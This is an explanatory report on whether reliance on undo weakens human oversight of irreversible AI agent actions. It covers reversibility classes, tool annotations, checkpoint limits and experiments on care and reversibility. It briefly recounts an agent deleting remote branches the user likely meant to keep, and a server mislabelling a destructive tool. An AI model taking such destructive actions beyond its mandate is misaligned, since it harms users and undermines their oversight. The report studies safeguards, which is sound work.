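# Undo habits and the oversight of irreversible AI agent actions

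## What is undo, and why might it matter for overseeing AI agents?

Undo is a command that returns a computer system to the state it had before an action. Word processors, spreadsheets, drawing programs and many mail services offer it, so their users can act first and check afterwards. AI agents now act for these same users. An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to edit files, run commands, send messages or buy goods, as well as answer questions. Agents can take some actions that no undo command can reverse.

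Suppose a shop owner has an agent answer a customer's complaint. The agent proposes changing the refund in the draft reply to £200. A box appears with an "Allow" button, and she clicks it. A minute later the agent proposes sending the reply, the same box appears, and she clicks again. If the refund should have been £20, she could have restored the old text in a few seconds at any point before the second click, but now the customer has a written promise of £200. She approved both actions in the same way, although only the first could be undone.

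It is an open empirical question whether long practice with reversible software leads people to check that second click too little. It helps to know first what undo does and why designers came to recommend it so strongly.

### How undo works

Undo is nearly as old as interactive computing. In *Ctrl-Z-the-world*, Prichep draws on the computer scientist Brad Myers, who traced the first recorded discussion of it to Warren Teitelman's 1966 doctoral thesis at MIT. The first working version came two years later in FRESS, Andries van Dam's early hypertext system. By the 1980s, undo had reached programs for home computers.

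Early undo worked only where a programmer had prepared for it. According to Xerox PARC's manual for Interlisp, a programming environment, each undoable operation had to save enough information on a history list to reverse its own effects. The software ran destructive commands without checking for them first, and undo could later restore whatever the operation had saved.

In 1984 Archer, Conway and Schneider published an influential formal model of user recovery. *Reflections on Undo*, by Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, illustrates the model with a text editor. The model has three lists. The user history records everything the person does, the active script holds the commands currently in effect, and the pending script holds commands that undo has removed but redo could bring back. Someone who types "hi" and then "everybody" has both commands in the active script and "hi everybody" on the screen.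 Undo moves the second command to the pending script, and the screen shows "hi". Redo moves it back. The user history now has four entries, because it also records the undo and the redo.

Mancini and colleagues show that no realistic system can have an undo command that always cancels the previous action, even when that action was itself an undo. If a user performs action A and then undoes it, the system returns to its starting state. A second undo must cancel the first, so it restores the result of A. If the user had instead performed a different action, B, from the same starting state, the second undo would have to restore the result of B. But the system is in the same state before the second undo in both cases, so A and B must have the same result. Real programs avoid this problem by keeping a hidden history alongside the visible document and treating undo differently from other commands,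 but they don't all do so in the same way. In experiments, even experienced Microsoft Word users struggled to work out what undo would do in some situations.

So what a person believes she can recover may differ from what the software can recover. In the model, undo reverses only changes to a state that the system has recorded, such as the text of a document, so it cannot take back a letter that someone else already has.

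### Why designers recommend it

Computers are useful because small actions have large effects, but this also makes slips damaging. In *Alas I am Undone*, Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) give the example of a writer who selects a whole document to change its font and accidentally hits the delete key. Software can't forbid the deletion, because people sometimes want it. Undo keeps the command available and makes the mistake easy to reverse, although they also warn that undo can create risk.

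Undo does more than rescue people from slips. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has included reversal of actions in his "golden rules" of interface design since the list first appeared in 1985. *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016) says that actions should be reversible as far as possible, because this relieves anxiety and encourages people to explore unfamiliar options. Alan Dix similarly told Prichep that when nothing is final, people can play, try different paths and learn quickly. Trying six fonts on a title page is an everyday example. These benefits are substantial, and any case against undo has to be weighed against them. However, the evidence for them is mostly designers' experience, and Shneiderman himself writes that his rules need validation in each domain.

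The confirmation box was an alternative to undo, but Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, thought it a poor one. In a book that Salon (2000) discussed, he argued that people who have seen "Are you sure?" a few times click "OK" by habit, even when they should click "Cancel". This is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that repeats without consequence. Platt made the same complaint in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), adding that he had never seen anyone gratefully click "No" in a confirmation box.

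Two years later Raskin's son Aza, also a designer, turned the complaint into a rule, which he used as the title of his *A List Apart* article, *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. He argued that making a warning more prominent fails because people only hurry to dismiss it. He thought requiring some unfamiliar effort fails too. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, which in his view drew attention to the typing and away from the decision. He preferred to let the deletion go ahead and make it easy to reverse, as Gmail did by showing an undo link after each deletion and keeping the message in the trash.

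Neither Platt nor Aza Raskin reported any measurements, and Raskin's readers soon found hard cases. One had accidentally deleted other people's text in a collaborative editor and wondered whose actions undo should reverse. Another doubted that people with urgent business would accept a delay on outgoing email, the usual way to make sending briefly reversible. Raskin was writing about people who delete their own work, where the software can keep a copy. Where a copy doesn't help, his rule provides no alternative to a warning, so designers are left with warnings, which he believed people learn to ignore.

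### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Database researchers had met this limit earlier. A database groups actions into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. Gray (1981) therefore separated "protected" actions, which the system can and must undo if a transaction fails, from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal, which one can only compensate for.

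Compensation may or may not be good enough, so it is useful to distinguish three cases:

- A reversible action is one whose earlier state the person or agent responsible can fully restore, before others have seen it or acted on it. Deleting a paragraph from a private draft is reversible.
- A compensable action is one that nobody can erase but somebody can partly make good. If a traveller books the wrong hotel night and the hotel refunds the charge, the money comes back, though the payment still happened and the traveller has lost some time.
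- An irreversible action has effects that nobody can restore or adequately make good. Telling a colleague about a friend's medical diagnosis is irreversible, since the colleague will go on knowing it.

Dix, Finlay and colleagues make a related distinction in *Human-Computer Interaction* between backward recovery, which returns to an earlier state, and forward recovery, which accepts the present state and works towards a better one. If a house of cards collapses, its builder can only recover forwards, by building it again.

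The same command can be reversible, compensable or irreversible depending on what it does and when someone tries to undo it. An email with the wrong meeting time is compensable, because a second email can correct it. An email that sends everyone's salaries to the wrong address is irreversible. An edit to a shared document is reversible until a colleague reads it and acts on it. More formal classifications exist, but these three categories are enough to state the problem.

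### Where agents ask, and where they do not

An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or refuse an action the agent proposes. In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, users have had to approve both changes they could rewind and changes they could not. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an earlier default under which the agent asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Claude Code can restore files to an earlier checkpoint, which undoes edits the agent made with its file-editing tools, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that checkpoints do not cover changes made by shell commands. A separate version-control system may still recover some of those.

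An engineering post from Anthropic includes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an AI agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the remote server that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

Dix, Finlay and colleagues describe a principle of commensurate effort, by which anything hard to undo should also be hard to do. A uniform prompt fits this principle poorly, because clicking a single "allow" button takes the same effort whether the action is easy or hard to undo.

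Many users stop approving an agent's actions one by one and turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets it act without asking each time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved some of their checking from before the agent acts to while it is acting. That works well for a long series of edits, but interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

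In the same research, 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions on Anthropic's public interface, or about one in 125, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and much of the sample was coding work, which involves many small edits. An agent that handles correspondence all day would presumably have a higher share of irreversible actions. Still, a programmer who approves every action may see a great many harmless ones before an irreversible one.

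Prompts are becoming rarer. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing them for most individual and team subscribers with an automated check that blocks risky actions (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If this pattern spreads, people will make fewer decisions about agents' actions, and a larger share of those decisions will concern actions that are hard to undo.

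### The hypothesis in three links

Oversight is what a person does to notice and stop an agent's wrong actions before or while they happen. It includes scrutiny, the checking a person does before allowing an action. Researchers can measure scrutiny by the time the person spends, the information they inspect and the errors they catch. This report uses "undo dependence" to mean relying on being able to reverse an action later instead of checking it first. The term is a working label, not an established diagnosis.

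The hypothesis is that undo dependence weakens people's oversight of irreversible agent actions. It requires three things to be true:

1. People check less while undo is available.
2. The lower level of checking carries over to actions that nobody can undo.
3. It persists when the person supervises an agent and does not act personally.

Each of these could be false while the others hold, and no known experiment has tested the whole chain.

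Checking less while undo is available would often be sensible. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and catches every error, and one action in a hundred is wrong. If undoing a bad edit takes a minute, checking saves an average of 0.6 seconds per edit, far less than the check takes. If a bad email takes three hours to sort out, checking saves an average of 108 seconds per email, far more than the check takes. So evidence for this link would not show that undo does harm. It would count against the link if an experiment gave undo to only some of the people doing the same task, and both groups took as long, inspected as much and caught as many errors before committing to their actions.

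The harm comes from carry-over, in which a habit learned in one setting persists in another where it no longer fits. In the example, the person keeps treating emails as if they were edits. There would be no harmful carry-over if people with long experience of undo slowed down as soon as it was gone and then caught as many errors as people who had never had it. They might even catch more, since undo lets people make many mistakes, reverse them and learn from them. A simpler explanation, which also needs to be ruled out, is that the person may not realise the action is irreversible. If a clear notice fully restored her checking, the cause would be missing information rather than habit.

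People who have become careless with their own irreversible actions may still be careful with an agent's, in which case the habit would not carry over to supervision. Someone may delete their own file out of habit, but reviewing an agent's proposal means judging another party's work, which they may trust less than their own.

It would also fail if people checked agents equally little whatever their history with undo, because something else, such as repetition, would then explain the lack of checking. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suspects that many click through by reflex. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even attentive users would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse. Neither figure separates the effect of undo from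 the effect of seeing the same prompt hundreds of times. That would require an experiment that varies people's experience of undo while keeping the prompts the same.

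## Which agent actions cannot be undone, and can software tell?

People can only take extra care over an irreversible action if they know it is irreversible, and they usually need the agent's software to flag it. Software can currently identify many actions that nobody could take back, such as emailing a customer. It is much worse at establishing that an action is reversible, because this depends on what the system saved, who has permission to restore it and what other people have done since.

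### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- The system has a full record of that state, either in a version history or in a copy it made before the action.
- The person or agent responsible already has the authority to write the state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

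The shop owner's draft reply, with its mistaken £200 refund, meets all three. After the agent sends it, she may still have an exact copy of the earlier draft and full control of her account, but the customer has read the promise. An agent that removes its own access to a shared folder can't restore it, even if a log records exactly which permissions it had, because only the folder's owner can grant them again.

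Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions in a scale of five classes, which they designed to help decide when an agent may act without asking:

- **R0, no effect.** The action changes nothing outside the agent. For example, an agent reads a row from a database.
- **R1, restorable.** All three conditions hold. An agent records some edits in Git, a version-control system that stores successive states of a project.
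- **R2, compensable.** A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent of the old state, at a limited cost. An agent adds a table to a database and can delete it again, though this may leave a small trace.
- **R3, hard to recover.** Recovery needs another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work. An agent closes a browser tab that contains a half-finished form.
- **R4, irreversible.** The action discloses something, destroys it for good or has another consequence that nobody can recall or make good. An agent emails a customer.

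R1, R2 and R4 roughly match this report's reversible, compensable and irreversible actions, but the boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Waghmare and Sufi put every message an agent deliberately sends to an outsider in R4, even an email with the wrong meeting time, which a second email could correct. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation can follow it.

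Waghmare and Sufi's program classifies a proposed action by looking up the tool and then checking the details of the request. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. The program puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4. Rules can lower the class for particular safe requests, but they are easy to get wrong. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the command normally used to read data, may call a function that changes data.

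*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed action, gives the action a graded score and blocks it if the score is too low. Both approaches need reliable information about what each tool does.

### Labels on tools

Much of that information could come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A company that wants agents to use its service can publish an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "delete file" or "send message". The user works in a host application, such as a coding assistant or chat app, which runs the model and forwards its requests to the server.

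A server's developer can attach four optional hints, called annotations, to each tool. According to a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, they indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive rather than additive, whether repeating the same request is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. When a hint is missing, the default is the cautious one, so a tool with no hints is treated as one that may make changes, including destructive ones, and may reach outside systems.

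None of the hints indicates whether the action can be reversed. A tool that sends email only adds a message, so its author might reasonably label it non-destructive, yet nobody can unsend the message. A tool that deletes files is destructive even if the service keeps deleted files for a month.

To measure how much the hints leave out, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and rated each one. They put 333 in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). By these ratings, about a fifth of the tools are irreversible, as are more than half of the 203 that change anything.

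They then translated the hints into the same classes. Read-only tools went into R0, and tools that changed things and reached outside systems went into R4. The remaining tools went into R3 if they were destructive and R1 otherwise. No combination of hints could produce R2. The class based on hints differed from the registry rating for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. It was more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33.

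Some of these differences would change which tools a user is asked to approve. Waghmare and Sufi's program asks for approval for tools rated R2 or higher. If it had relied on the hints alone, it would not have asked about 20 tools that they had rated R2 or higher, including ten irreversible ones that the hints marked as read-only. It would also have asked about 41 tools that they had rated R0 or R1.

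The comparison shows that the hints cannot express compensation, and that choosing between the hints and the registry ratings would change which actions reach the user for approval. It doesn't show whether the hint or the rating is wrong when they disagree, because the ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. The counts also don't show how often agents act irreversibly, since an agent may use one tool hundreds of times and another never.

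To review the draft ratings, Sufi went through 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 (about half) matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, where disagreement was common. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

Sufi kept 28 of the 34 sampled R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools in their original classes. It kept one of the 31 R1 tools in its class and moved the other 30 to a higher one. Many differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

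This check was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 tools, approved in batches ratings that an AI had proposed. The AI made at least one mistake, proposing R0 for a browser tool that can write its output to a file. So the matches are weak evidence that the ratings are right. The disagreement about R1 is more informative, because even the people who defined "restorable" could not apply it consistently.

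In practice, hints are often missing. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers of one common type from the official MCP directory and managed to start 195 of them. These offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no hints. Nearly all the servers had hints on either every tool (72 servers) or none (122).

Hosts also make little use of the hints that exist. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents. In 39 of them, a hint that a tool was destructive had no effect. Seven of these asked for approval before ordinary tool requests anyway, and the other 32 had no approval step by default.

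A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files, so the standard requires hosts to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked how a host could use information it could not trust.

A host could instead ask the user to approve every tool that isn't labeled as safe. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of all hosts doing this. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications, and found that the share of pairs with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But for tools that a simple filter had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs requiring approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many unnecessary prompts may well stop reading them.

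Language models may do better than labels if they can read a tool's code. Yao and colleagues had two models read the code of 366 tools and judge whether each was destructive, with a third model to settle disagreements. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases the models were too cautious, calling an action destructive when the people judged it reversible or harmless. This is promising, but a tool's code doesn't show whether a particular company keeps backups, or whether a colleague has already read the document the agent is about to change.

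### How often agents act irreversibly

The best available figure for actual use comes from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take four irreversible actions a day.

This is far below the fifth of tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated irreversible, but their figure is a share of tools rather than of calls. A coding agent might edit files for an hour and then publish the result once. One call out of hundreds would be irreversible, even if publishing were one of five tools it used.

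Because of privacy rules, Anthropic's staff could not check Claude's classifications by hand against the underlying data. Claude also judged each call on its own, which can miss harm that comes from several calls combined. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then open a web address that contains a sentence from it. Each call might look like harmless reading, but together they disclose the sentence to whoever runs the website. Waghmare and Sufi's program tries to catch such cases. Once a session has read data, it raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

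Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, which probably lowers the estimate. But Anthropic could not separate real work from tests, which may raise it, because an email sent in a test may never reach anyone. The data cover only Anthropic's own models in late 2025 and early 2026. The figure is good evidence that apparently irreversible calls were a small minority in that traffic, but it may not hold for other kinds of work.

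### When undo erases a colleague's work

Restoring an earlier state can do damage even when the copy of it is complete. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a case in which an agent edits a text file, a second writer changes a different paragraph, and someone later wants to remove the agent's edit. They tried three recovery methods on four versions of the file.

The simplest method restored the whole file to its state before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake, but in all four cases it also erased the second writer's paragraph. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. Because the second writer had changed it, this method did nothing, and both the later work and the mistake remained. The third method, a three-way merge, compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept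 the later paragraph every time. But when the second writer had changed the same line as the agent, the merge could not separate the two edits and left the decision to a person.

The same thing happened with a database when an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the user's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

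In an experiment with Git, an agent recorded a change and a colleague then recorded another on top of it. A command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed the colleague's change from the project's current history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file remained on disk. Waghmare and Sufi had rated this Git tool R1, restorable.

These are a few hand-picked cases with artificial data, so they don't show how often undo destroys later work. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that an action is always reversible. The cases also show why a fixed reversibility label on a tool is not enough. An edit may be easy to reverse for ten minutes, until a colleague starts working on the same file.

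Whether an action can be undone depends on the setting as well as the timing, so no single class is correct for a tool called "close tab". In another test, Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it. In the versions and configurations they used, text in an ordinary text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of the three.

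### What coding agents' undo buttons restore

Many coding agents save checkpoints, which are copies of the user's files that the user can later restore. The user can usually rewind the conversation too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that this is easy because the conversation is data, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. Software cannot always undo changes to the outside world.

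Several companies' documentation pages describe these limits, including VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Cline's *Checkpoints* and GitHub's page on Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. The table compares these tools with Claude Code.

| Coding agent | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | The affected project files and the conversation | Effects of terminal commands, network requests, deployments and changes to external services |
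| Anthropic's Claude Code | Edits from its own file-editing tools, and the conversation | Changes from shell commands, most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), and linked files |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | Files that Copilot changed, and the conversation | Files that the user has edited since, files over 10 MB, and any turn that changed more than 500 files |
| Replit | Project files, settings and the conversation, plus the development database if the user selects it | The production database, which a live app uses and which needs a separate procedure |
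| Cline | Project files, with a snapshot after every edit or command, and the conversation | Anything outside the project files |

Better engineering can close some of these gaps. An agent from Nous Research takes a snapshot of local files before it runs common destructive shell commands, such as those that delete or overwrite files. But the snapshot can't recall an email or restore a customer's record on another company's server. Reversing those effects requires help from the service concerned, which may not offer any. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability in such systems and finds that reversing outside effects is rarer still.

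Where an agent runs can determine whether the user gets a restore button. In 2026, a user of the coding editor Cursor reported that the button had disappeared. A reply in the forum thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, said that cloud agents lack the button by design because their changes happen on a remote machine.

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell what an undo feature does. A September 2026 version of GitHub's page on Copilot CLI says that rewinding restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. This is like the cautious method in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment. But a warning on the same page says that rewinding reverts the whole workspace, including the user's own edits, and deletes any newer files. The warning is probably left over from an older design, because a June version of the page described rewinding the same way. A user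 who believes the wrong passage could lose an afternoon's work or avoid a rewind that would have been safe.

The more common danger is that a rollback looks more complete than it is. Suppose an agent edits three files, runs a command that changes a live database and publishes a new version of a website. The user spots a mistake and restores the checkpoint. The files return to their earlier state and the agent's later messages disappear, so her screen looks as it did before, but the database and website remain changed. The rollback may also have removed the messages that would have reminded her to repair them. *Task-State Governance* calls this a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility" and proposes that the rollback window mark each effect it can't reverse.

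Current products do some of this. Claude Code warns the user when it has skipped linked files and says how many. But it doesn't track files that shell commands change, so the count presumably leaves them out. VS Code's documentation directs users to the recovery controls of outside services, but only people who read it will know.

Other companies make broader claims about undo. Replit opens its page by promising users that they "never have to worry about losing" their work, and explains only further down that a rollback does not change the database by default. Cline goes further and presents checkpoints as an alternative to "carefully reviewing every change before approving". It tells users to let the agent move fast and roll back if something goes wrong, because the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero".

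Cline is recommending that users rely on undo instead of checking. This shows what one company tells its users, but not how many follow the advice. The advice may well be sound for edits to project files, which one click can restore. But Cline's suggested workflow auto-approves commands as well as edits, and a command can delete a remote database, which a snapshot of the project files can't restore.

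## Does having undo make people less careful while they have it?

Whether Cline's advice is sound depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how reliably the user can reverse it. People who weigh these factors should check less when undo is easy and reliable, and experiments with puzzles suggest that they do. But in a visual search experiment, people who could correct their answers were about as accurate on their first attempt as people who could not.

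### When a check is worth the time

The earlier comparison of edits and emails treated undo as either certain or impossible. Many agent actions fall somewhere in between. Suppose the shop owner is deciding whether to check an action before she allows it. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, and c the time the check takes. If she lets an error through, undo works in time with probability s and takes u minutes. Otherwise the error stands and costs her L minutes. Checking saves time on average when

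p × d × [s × u + (1 − s) × L] > c

The term in square brackets is the average loss from an error that gets through. Multiplying it by p × d gives the average loss that a check prevents, since a check helps only when the action is wrong and she spots the error.

In this example, 2% of actions are wrong, and a check takes half a minute and catches 80% of errors. Undoing an error takes one minute, and an error that isn't undone wastes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. The table shows how much time a check saves as undo becomes more reliable.

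| Chance that undo works in time | Average time a check saves | Worth 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 minutes | Yes |
| 90% | 97 seconds | Yes |
| 97% | 30 seconds | About even |
| 99% | 11 seconds | No |
| 100% | 1 second | No |

Checking stops being worthwhile once undo works more than about 97% of the time. This threshold depends on the stakes and on the agent. If an error that isn't undone wastes 10,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile until undo works about 99.7% of the time. If it wastes only 100 minutes, the threshold falls to about 69%. It falls to nearly the same level if the agent makes a tenth as many errors, because each check is then less useful.

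Someone who stops checking ordinary edits may therefore be using her time well, but not if she overestimates s, the chance that a rollback works. Suppose she skips the check because she believes a rollback works 99% of the time, when it really works 90% of the time. She then loses an average of 67 seconds per skipped check. She is unlikely to learn this from experience, because the loss comes from rare errors that she can't undo, which occur in only one action in 500 and take up two working days each.

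Somebody also has to notice the error while undo can still reverse it. In a word processor this is often easy, because a misplaced paragraph is on the screen. If an agent deletes files on a remote server, people may not notice until they need them. The formula also leaves out the effort of looking for errors afterwards. If the user has to inspect every result to find the bad ones, undo postpones her checking but may not reduce it much.

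### How much care people think a decision needs

In 1978 the psychologists Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell proposed a theory of how people choose a method for making a decision. As Marcy (1990) explains in *Accountability of the Decision Maker*, the methods range from habit and simple rules, through thinking the options over, to formal analysis with special training or equipment. People tend to believe that laborious methods are more likely to give the right answer, but they dislike the effort, so they pick the method with the largest net gain. If they can't change a decision later, being right is worth more to them, which can justify a more laborious method.

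*Problem solving strategies* (1978), which developed this theory further, specifies that people choose the method from which they expect to gain the most. If the theory is right, people will check less carefully when they believe they can undo an action, whether or not they actually can.

McAllister, Mitchell and Beach tested the effect of reversibility in 1979. By Marcy's account, participants in one experiment chose more analytic methods when they could not change their decision, and participants in another actually used such methods. They also felt more pressure to be correct and considered the task more important. This supports the idea that people take less care over decisions they can reverse.

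The effect may be stronger in some cases than in others. Huffman (1978), in *The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior*, mentions McAllister's finding that its strength varied with the experimental situation and the type of participant.

Huffman, who worked in the same research programme, tested how much reversibility affects people's judgments. She asked 40 students to imagine making eight business decisions, such as whether to move to a new office or which of two employees to lay off. Some descriptions said that the decision maker could change course later, and others said that the company would have to live with the choice. The students rated the time, effort and analysis each decision required on 100-point scales. On average, they rated irreversible decisions higher than reversible ones for time (about 65 versus 56), effort (66 versus 59) and analysis (67 versus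 61).

But irreversibility had no significant effect on which methods the students considered appropriate. The methods they could rate were using a rule of thumb, imagining how each option would turn out, and scoring the possible outcomes. Huffman talked to some of the students afterwards and learned that many thought rules of thumb unsuitable for any business decision. That may have hidden an effect, since those students were seriously considering only two of the methods.

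These ratings show that people think irreversible decisions deserve somewhat more care, but not that people take that care when the decision is their own and they are busy. The descriptions also stated plainly whether each decision was permanent, while a user clicking through an agent's approval prompts may have no such reminder.

### What people do when undo becomes costly

O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, varied how much effort undo took and observed what people did. They reasoned that it makes sense to work out a solution in one's head before acting when each step takes a lot of effort, but that trying something to see what happens is reasonable when steps take little.

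The first experiment used the slide-jump puzzle, in which pieces change places by sliding into a gap or jumping over a neighbour. The researchers made the undo command harder to use but left the ordinary moves alone. People planned more when undo was harder to use, and they solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

O'Hara and Payne provide the most direct evidence that easy undo makes people less careful, because they changed only the undo command. Their planning result matters more than the shorter solutions, which could partly reflect people backtracking less because it took more effort. They made undo harder to use, though, which is not quite the same as taking it away.

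In two further experiments, O'Hara and Payne locked the interface for a short time after each action. One used the eight-puzzle, in which people slide numbered tiles around a small frame, and the other used a task resembling office administration. In both, people planned more when the delay was longer. The office task suggests that the effect extends beyond puzzles. However, a delay after every action slows acting as well as undoing, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

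A 1998 experiment by O'Hara and Payne had the same limitation. Some people moved each tile in the eight-puzzle by pressing one key, while others had to type a string of characters. *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006) reports that the people who typed paused longer between moves and needed fewer moves. Their comments while thinking aloud also suggested more planning.

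Waldron and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 72 students. Each student rearranged ten coloured blocks in a grid to match a target pattern, and clicked a button when they thought they had finished. Half of the students moved a block by selecting it and pressing an arrow key. The others had to type a command such as "move_left", which took about 2.5 seconds longer.

The students who typed averaged 35.8 moves per puzzle, compared with 44.6 for those who used the arrow keys. They looked at the target pattern more often (29 times per puzzle versus 19) and spent over 60% longer looking at it. They also wrongly declared a puzzle complete less often (0.09 times per puzzle versus 0.16).

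The students who typed took more time, inspected more information and let fewer errors through, which are the usual signs of greater scrutiny. However, they took longer over each puzzle partly because of the typing itself. The students with the arrow keys may have been sensible to work faster and less carefully, since a wrong move had very little consequence for them.

People don't always make this trade well, though. In *The Influence of Source and Cost of Information Access*, Gray and Fu (2000) had students program a simulated video recorder. One group had to click on a box to uncover each detail of the show they were recording, such as its channel. These students seldom went back to verify what they had entered. In their successful attempts, they uncovered a detail 149 times just before entering it, but only 33 times just after.

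These students needed more attempts than a group that had to memorise the details beforehand, which suggests that they trusted their memories too much. Gray and Fu propose that people save effort on the immediate step even when this means more work overall. Their experiment didn't vary undo, so it bears only on the effort of checking. But if they are right, people will give a few seconds of checking more weight than the formula does, and will sometimes skip checks that would have been worthwhile. Even one extra click could then discourage people from checking.

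### When people can correct their last answer

Undo might also help people fix their mistakes without changing their first attempts. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found evidence of this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. The participants pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Fleck and Mitroff told them to treat the task like airport security, keeping the line moving without missing anything dangerous.

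Ten observers could reverse their previous answer by pressing another key during the next trial, and the other ten could not. Neither group received feedback. A tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the images, depending on the block of trials. The table shows the percentage of tools that each group missed.

| Images with a tool | Missed without the option to correct | Missed at first with the option | Still missed after corrections |
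|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Observers who could correct their answers did no worse at first than those who could not, which suggests that the option did not make them careless. They initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, against 31% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their corrections then reduced the misses to 10%.

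Fleck and Mitroff concluded that observers had often seen the tool but pressed the wrong key too quickly. When tools are rare, observers get used to answering "no". About 94% of the corrections reversed a missed tool. Even observers who couldn't correct their answers slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake. This suggests that they sometimes realised it themselves.

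This result counts against the idea that undo makes people careless, but the experiment was small. Each observer saw only 20 of the rarest tools, so one miss changed their score by five percentage points. With ten people in each group, a modest drop in care could easily have gone undetected. Fleck and Mitroff reported detailed response times only for observers who couldn't correct their answers, so the others may have answered faster without becoming less accurate. They also told observers that any corrections would be recorded, which may have discouraged careless first answers.

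Correction helps only when people notice their own mistakes. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave observers a similar second chance with realistic images of baggage, but this did not eliminate the problem of missed rare targets. Miyazaki's *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (2015) notes that later studies found only a marginal effect of correction when the search was difficult.

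The likely explanation is that observers in a difficult search often don't see the target at all. Someone who never saw the knife in a suitcase has no reason to press the correction key. In the formula, s can be high when a person presses the wrong button and close to zero when she doesn't recognise the error. Suppose a user allows an agent to send an email to the wrong address. A brief chance to cancel could let her stop the email if she realises a second later that she clicked too soon, but she probably won't use it if she read the address and saw nothing wrong.

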